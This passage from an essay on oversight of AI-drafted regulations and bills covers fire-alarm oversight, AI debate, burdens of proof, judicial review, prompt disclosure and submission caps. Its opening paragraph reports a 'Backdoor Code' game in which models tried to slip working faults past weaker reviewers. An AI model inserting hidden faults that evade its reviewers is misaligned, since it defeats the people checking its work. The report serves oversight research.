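Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to finding a hidden provision. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest model had no more than about a 50% chance of getting a fault past the weakest reviewers, so the 10% estimate depends on the trend continuing. More capable models succeeded more often because more of the faults they wrote worked as intended, not because they disguised them better.

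### Patrols and alarms

Congress relies on opponents too. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators routinely inspect what agencies do, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for people to complain. According to McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?*, legislators usually prefer alarms because complaints take little of their time and come from voters who will be grateful for help. Routine inspection earns few votes, while responding to an alarm "grabs headlines", according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016).

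Notice-and-comment rulemaking helps people raise the alarm because it requires an agency to announce its plan before acting. Legislators then don't have to master the technical details, much as the official in the school bus dispute didn't have to read the whole rule. But lawsuits and legislative debates differ from AI debate in important ways.

| | AI debate | Lawsuit against a rule | Opposition in a legislature |
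|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an opponent? | Always | Only if someone sues | Usually, unless both parties want the bill |
| Are the two sides evenly matched? | Yes, if they are copies of one model | It depends on money, lawyers and access to data | It depends on staff and time |
| Who decides? | A judge whose only task is to pick the right side | A judge who rules on the law | Members who may vote with their party whatever the argument |

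Whoever hears an alarm has to decide whether to believe it. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that a group's complaint is more credible if it took money or effort to make, if the group would suffer for lying, or if the group is known to want what Congress wants. The groups that a regulation affects often hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, so Congress has to discount much of what they say.

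AI weakens one of these signs. McCubbins argued that the expense of taking part shows how seriously a group takes an issue. A chatbot can now write in minutes a detailed objection that once took a lawyer a week, so an objection's length and polish are much weaker evidence of how much the sender cares.

Alarms can also be too frequent. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, discuss appeals court judges who dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a bad decision. If a judge dissents too often, the Supreme Court may stop paying attention. Voters may likewise ignore an election challenger's warnings, because everyone knows the challenger wants the incumbent to lose. Cameron and Gordon conclude that these warnings can still be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

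This may help explain why Democrats' objections to the AI clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act had so little effect in the House. Republicans expected Democrats to attack the bill whatever it contained. A member could have confirmed what Democrats said about the clause by reading two pages, but first had to take it seriously enough to look.

### When nobody complains

An alarm works only if someone who knows about the problem wants to report it. Cameron and Gordon describe research on service agencies, whose clients complain when an agency wrongly denies them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Similarly, contractors who save money through the gap in the school bus rule have no reason to mention it, and parents may not learn about it until a bus crashes.

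Even people who know about a harm may stay silent if each loses only a little. McCubbins points out that legislators risk little politically by ignoring such groups, because people who don't take part in a rulemaking are also unlikely to organize at an election. Others may complain but lack legal standing to sue, or may discover the problem after the deadline.

An oversight office could respond by having an AI model list the best objections to every draft and a person check the most serious ones. This would be a patrol, since it wouldn't depend on anyone complaining, but the reviewer would start with specific objections instead of having to find them. It would be particularly useful for government contracts, which the public often sees only after officials have signed them. The office would still need the contract, time to check the objections, and the power to delay the signing.

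### Unequal opponents

AI debaters are often evenly matched because they are copies of one model, but a small town challenging a federal rule may have one lawyer against an agency's whole legal department. McCubbins notes that elaborate procedures favor groups with money for representation. The original rules of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, required it to have outside groups write its regulations. It couldn't afford to pay them properly, so only groups willing to bear the cost themselves took part.

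AI can make the writing cheaper for a poor group, but it helps less with work that requires laboratory tests, expert witnesses or data that only the agency holds. A company could also use AI to raise 200 objections that a small opponent would have to answer. Limiting each side to its ten best objections would prevent this, but it might exclude the objection that mattered most.

### Disputes about values

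A judge can't settle every dispute by looking up a line of text. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that requiring frequent brake inspections would prevent two serious crashes a year, and that the cost would lead districts to cancel bus routes for 3,000 rural children. They could debate either number, but if they still disagree about whether the rule is worth it, the judge has to weigh safety against access to school.

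Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a choice between vacations in Alaska and Bali. One debater says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Debate suits this decision because the judge is the traveler, and nobody is better placed to say which trip the traveler would prefer once the facts are clear. But an official who judges a debate about a school bus rule is choosing for other people, who may weigh the same facts differently.

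Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics. They warn that it may work differently on value judgments, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A debater could win by learning what the official cares about and describing the rule in those terms. Debate could still help by separating factual disagreements from the rest, so that elected representatives know what they are voting on.

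## Who has to prove what, and by when

A reviewer may run out of time, or hear both sides of a debate and still not know whether a rule is sound. The outcome then depends on whether the rule takes effect by default, as a final regulation does, or needs approval first, as a bill does.

Suppose an agency releases 20 draft rules on the same day, and the only reviewer needs 50 hours to check each one. Each draft takes effect after 30 days unless the reviewer proves it has a serious defect. The reviewer has about 168 working hours in that time, which is enough to check three drafts, so the other 17 take effect unchecked. With a deadline of 25 weeks, the reviewer could check all 20.

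Now suppose a draft has no effect until the agency shows that it is sound. The agency then has a reason to make checking easy, so it spends 60 hours per draft collecting the sources, calculations and a list of related statutes. This cuts each check to 20 hours.

| Who has to prove something | Deadline | Drafts checked in 30 days | Drafts that take effect unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, that a draft is defective | 30 days | 3 | 17 |
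| The reviewer, that a draft is defective | 25 weeks | 3 | None |
| The agency, that a draft is sound | None | 8 | None |

In the last row, the reviewer finishes all 20 drafts in ten weeks, and a sound draft waits about five weeks on average. This requires 1,200 extra hours of work from the agency.

The agency could have AI write the supporting material, but this helps only if the material is easier to check than the draft. A list of sources with page numbers might be, while a persuasive essay about the rule's merits would itself need checking. The agency also cannot prove that a draft has no defects, so a workable system has to require specific checks, such as a comparison with each statute the draft cites. The default also favors existing law. It blocks a careless repeal, but it also keeps a dangerous machine in use while the agency proves that a safety rule is sound.

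US rulemaking mixes the two systems. An agency must give reasons for a rule, but no court examines them unless someone sues. Some rules take effect before the public comment period ends. Comments on the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Implementing Regulation for National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2026) were due on July 15, a month after the rule took effect.

### What an agency has to show in court

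Arbitrary-and-capricious review tests how an agency reasoned. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, an agency can fail this review by relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, contradicting its own evidence, or giving an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise.

Ascher and Lewis, the Governing for Impact writers who expect rubber-stamped AI rules to fail in court, argue that AI models are prone to these errors. A model may leave out evidence if it loses track of a long record, and it gives the agency an unsupported explanation if it invents a study.

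They also rely on older cases about mathematical models, which require an agency to explain a model's assumptions and give "a full analytical defense" of any part that critics challenge. If the same duty covers language models, the agency would have to explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model, and why it trusts the results. Officials who had only approved the output could not give that explanation.

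Their other arguments concern the agency's own thinking. An agency must consider public comments before it acts, and a federal appeals court has warned officials against relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of those comments. An AI summary could be skewed too. Officials also must not have completely closed minds. Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has proved that an official did, but an agency could prompt a model never to concede a point.

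Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* calls these arguments "reasonable—albeit untested". In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge a rule mostly by what the agency publishes. They think a judge is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the rule weighs the evidence, answers the major comments and explains the choice. Learning about AI use might still lead a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons to rule against it. They think an agency would be safer if its model proposed three standards, with the advantages of each, and officials chose among them.

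The arguments about errors in the text are stronger because judges can accept them without making new law. A judge who finds an invented study doesn't need to know who invented it. The arguments about how officials thought would require a judge to look beyond the published rule.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues that judges should examine agencies' use of AI. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. A model might consider them anyway, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. Human officials can do the same, and courts deal with this by checking that they followed the right procedures. The article replies that AI, unlike human judgment, is optional for agencies, and that officials swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing.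 These are good reasons not to let a model choose the standard, but they are weaker where scientists choose it and a model only helps explain their choice.

Rushing a rule may carry a legal risk. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant rules, found that those completed faster appeared more likely to lose when challenged in court. But agencies may hurry their most controversial rules, so speed itself might not be the cause.

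### Challenging what nobody can detect

Courts normally trust an agency's account of how it reached a decision. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes this *presumption of regularity* as limited but powerful. Judges presume that the agency followed a valid process and that its stated reasons are genuine, but not that the rule is lawful or reasonable. Because of this presumption, challengers usually can't demand internal messages or question officials under oath.

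The presumption saves a lot of checking. Without it, every lawsuit over a rule could turn into an investigation of who read which comment, and a small slip could hold up a useful rule for months. To overcome it, challengers need clear evidence that something irregular happened. If they have that, a judge can order the agency to hand over documents and let the challengers question its staff.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that AI exposes a gap in this arrangement. To sue over an agency's improper use of AI, a challenger has to know which rules the agency wrote with it. Agencies don't say, and AI-written text can pass undetected, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The evidence is in the agency's files, which the challenger can't get access to without evidence.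 The public has never known exactly who wrote each part of a rule, but Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable while people could assume that the agency controlled the writing. Dooling and Ascher write in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in one final rule that it had used AI but declined to say how.

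A lawsuit over canceled grants suggests what such files might contain. In 2025, DOGE staff pasted descriptions of National Endowment for the Humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They adopted its answers wholesale and canceled more than 1,400 grants. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, which ChatGPT flagged because the event had affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government said ChatGPT had only provided "context", but the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. Ascher (2026) points out in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare. Government Executive reports that the public learned of the prompts through the lawsuit.

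Dooling's point applies to challenges about process. A trucking company that finds an agency misread a statute in writing a rule can sue over the mistake without knowing what software the agency used. It needs to know about AI only if it wants to argue that nobody at the agency considered the matter. Kranz lists unusual speed, contradictory public statements and objections from career staff as possible signs of irregularity, so officials who boast that a chatbot can write rules in minutes may give the company some evidence for that argument.

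### When writing took effort

Courts and the public have also treated an agency's written reasons as a sign that someone thought about the rule. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida argues that this worked because only people could write such reasons. A detailed reply to a comment showed that someone had read and engaged with it.

Aida imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyze the comments and write the final notice, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might get longer explanations and more individual replies than usual and think the department took extra care, though it's possible that nobody there read even the best comment in full.

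One reply is that agencies were often writing justifications for decisions they had already made. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, observe that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposal. Murphy (2014) went further in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, writing that notice and comment is, "to a rounding error, a means for establishing a record for judicial review".

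Aida doubts that agencies are so fixed in their views. Courts have a test for whether a final rule has strayed too far from the proposal, which suggests that agencies do change their rules after hearing from the public. She also thinks AI could make a closed-minded agency worse, because a manager could prompt a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" without the risk that an employee would have second thoughts while writing. But models don't always comply. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong.

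The reply does show that written reasons were never good evidence of an open mind, but they were better evidence of knowledge and effort. Several people had to learn the record well to write 200 pages defending an air quality standard, and the agency had to give up other work. A judge could reasonably infer that somebody there understood the evidence, even if the decision had come first. That inference is much weaker if a model can write the 200 pages in an hour.

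One response would be to require officials who have a duty to give reasons to write those reasons themselves, as Dooling argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She notes that judges sometimes discover a problem with their view of a case only when they try to write the opinion. In her view, editing an outsider's draft isn't enough, because a busy official will tend to accept its framing of the question. This requirement would preserve the thinking but give up most of the time that AI could save. Dooling and Potter report in *Regulatory Body Shops* that some agencies already lack the staff to write their own rules and hire contractors to help.

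### Disclosing models and prompts

Agencies could instead disclose their use of AI. In 2025, Governing for Impact asked the Office of Personnel Management to reveal whether it had used AI on a proposed rule about federal employees. The questions listed in Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* cover the product, its training data, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff had used and checked them.

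Seeing an agency's prompts can save reviewers a lot of work. A reviewer who saw the prompt "rebut and reject all critical comments" would learn more from it than from hundreds of polished replies. But an agency that expects to publish its prompts will word them more carefully, and if it leaves some out, Dooling's problem returns. Disclosure also gives reviewers more to read. If staff exchanged 3,000 messages with a model, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 50 hours.

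The agency may not have the right to disclose some of the information. The Regulatory Review notes that commercial licenses often protect a model's design and training data from disclosure. Agencies could insist on terms that allow disclosure when they buy AI, though some vendors might then refuse to sell to them.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Since *Portland Cement* (1973), courts have required agencies to disclose the important facts and studies behind a proposal in time for the public to respond. Crews writes in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI* that this doctrine could plausibly cover an agency's AI-generated forecast, but probably not its use of AI to sort comments. Asking for prompts would stretch the doctrine further. Brett Kavanaugh, before he joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the doctrine is incompatible with the text of the Administrative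 Procedure Act. A court asked to order the disclosure of prompts might therefore refuse and reject the whole doctrine, ending everyone's right under it to see the underlying studies.

Crews would rather let agencies develop customs that courts could later enforce. This avoids the legal risk, but it leaves today's challengers without the information, and agencies might settle on a custom of disclosing very little. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that document and audit their AI, which would at least give agencies a reason to disclose more.

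### Drafting no more than staff can review

*Some First Principles* proposes that human capacity to oversee AI should limit how much agencies use it. If an office has 10,000 hours for review each year and a proper review takes 50, it would accept no more than 200 drafts a year, however many the software could produce.

This limit targets the overload directly, but an agency under pressure could double the limit by declaring that a proper review takes only 25 hours. A fixed minimum number of hours per draft would prevent that, though a time sheet can't show whether the reviewer was paying attention. The limit also delays good rules. If an office could have issued 50 more sound rules, the people those rules would have helped have to wait until the office hires more reviewers or gets better tools.

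Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that checking the evidence an AI system gathered, and looking for what it missed, would probably take longer than having experts gather the evidence themselves. On that view, the limit would leave little room for AI. The claim is much more plausible for setting a new pollution standard than for correcting an address, so an agency would need different limits for different work.

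### Time to read

A minimum reading period gives outsiders time to find problems before a text takes effect. Crews traces the usual 30-day minimum for public comments to a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. Agencies widely adopted the minimum, and courts now use it as a benchmark.

A fixed review period works less well as the amount of text grows. Thirty days may be plenty for one rule but far too little for 20 on the same subject. A period that grew by a day for every 100 pages would have given the House about ten days, instead of eight hours, to read the 1,037-page One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would also have given drafters a reason to write shorter bills.

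The drawback is delay. The machine guards in the earlier example would prevent injuries worth $16 million a year, so each extra month of reading would cost about $1.3 million. A company that opposed the guards might ask for more time even if it had no substantive comments to make.

Emergencies require exceptions, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause". According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the Department of Veterans Affairs used this exception to withdraw a rule that had caused uncertainty about its effect on veterans' claims. The department argued that leaving the rule in place during a long process could undermine confidence in the benefits system. That was a reason to act quickly, but an agency can also claim urgency to avoid criticism. The damage would be limited if the law required a full comment period after an emergency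 rule and ended the rule automatically unless the agency renewed it with answers to the comments.

### Two papers a month

Some institutions limit how much each person can send them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

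Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have had some effect, since submissions might have risen more without it. If 1,000 people had each been submitting ten papers a month, the limit would have removed 8,000 papers, unless co-authors submitted them instead. An astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would do this, because the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. The limit also doesn't affect new authors who submit one paper each.

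A similar cap on lawsuits would have the same weakness, since a company could file through its subsidiaries. It would also do more harm, because a tenant with three genuine claims might miss a legal deadline, while a scientist can post a third paper next month. Caps suit cases like Calderoli's millions of amendments, where one person submits far more than anyone could need. For courts, a limit on the length of each filing would save reading time without shutting anyone out, though complicated cases would need an exception.

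Agencies could get around a cap on the number of rules by combining several into one. Reviewers would have just as much to read, and a bad provision would be easier to hide.

### Fines or mandatory checks

Courts can punish people for filing bad work, or tell them how to check it. A California bill, SB 574, would take the second approach by requiring the lawyer responsible for a filing to personally read and verify every citation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Process over Product* (2026) objects that senior lawyers usually leave this work to junior colleagues or paralegals. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes 15 minutes, the check takes 7.5 hours. That would cost the client $7,500 if a senior lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour did it, or $1,500 if an assistant did it at $200 an hour.

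Judges in California can already fine lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. In May 2025 a federal court ordered lawyers to pay $31,100 over a brief with invented citations. The foundation prefers this approach because it lets a firm choose the cheapest method of checking citations that works, including software.

Whether a fine deters people depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose skipping a $1,500 check leads to a fine 2% of the time. The fine must exceed $75,000 for skipping the check to cost more, on average, than it saves. If an opposing lawyer raises the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $3,000 is enough. So fines work best for errors that are easy to find and prove, and they do little about a missing precedent that nobody notices.

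arXiv has the same difficulty with its own penalty, a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or an instruction that the model left in the text, according to CERN Courier (2026). This high standard protects honest authors, but careless ones can escape by deleting the obvious signs. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the penalty but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

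Large fines could also deter people with good claims. A law firm can absorb a $3,000 fine, but a tenant without a lawyer might drop a valid case rather than risk one. Courts could let such people correct a first mistake and fine only those who repeat it. Mandatory checks make more sense where a fine would come too late, such as when a mistake in a safety rule could kill someone before anyone sued.

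Fines would do little to deter an agency, because taxpayers would pay them. A judge can strike down a badly checked rule, but the officials who rushed it may have changed jobs by then. Judges could also penalize an agency by withdrawing the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials followed proper procedure. If an agency published invented sources, a court could treat them as evidence of an irregular process and let the challengers see the prompts and question the staff. Careful agencies would keep the presumption, so only those that had made such mistakes would have to spend months answering questions about how they wrote their rules.
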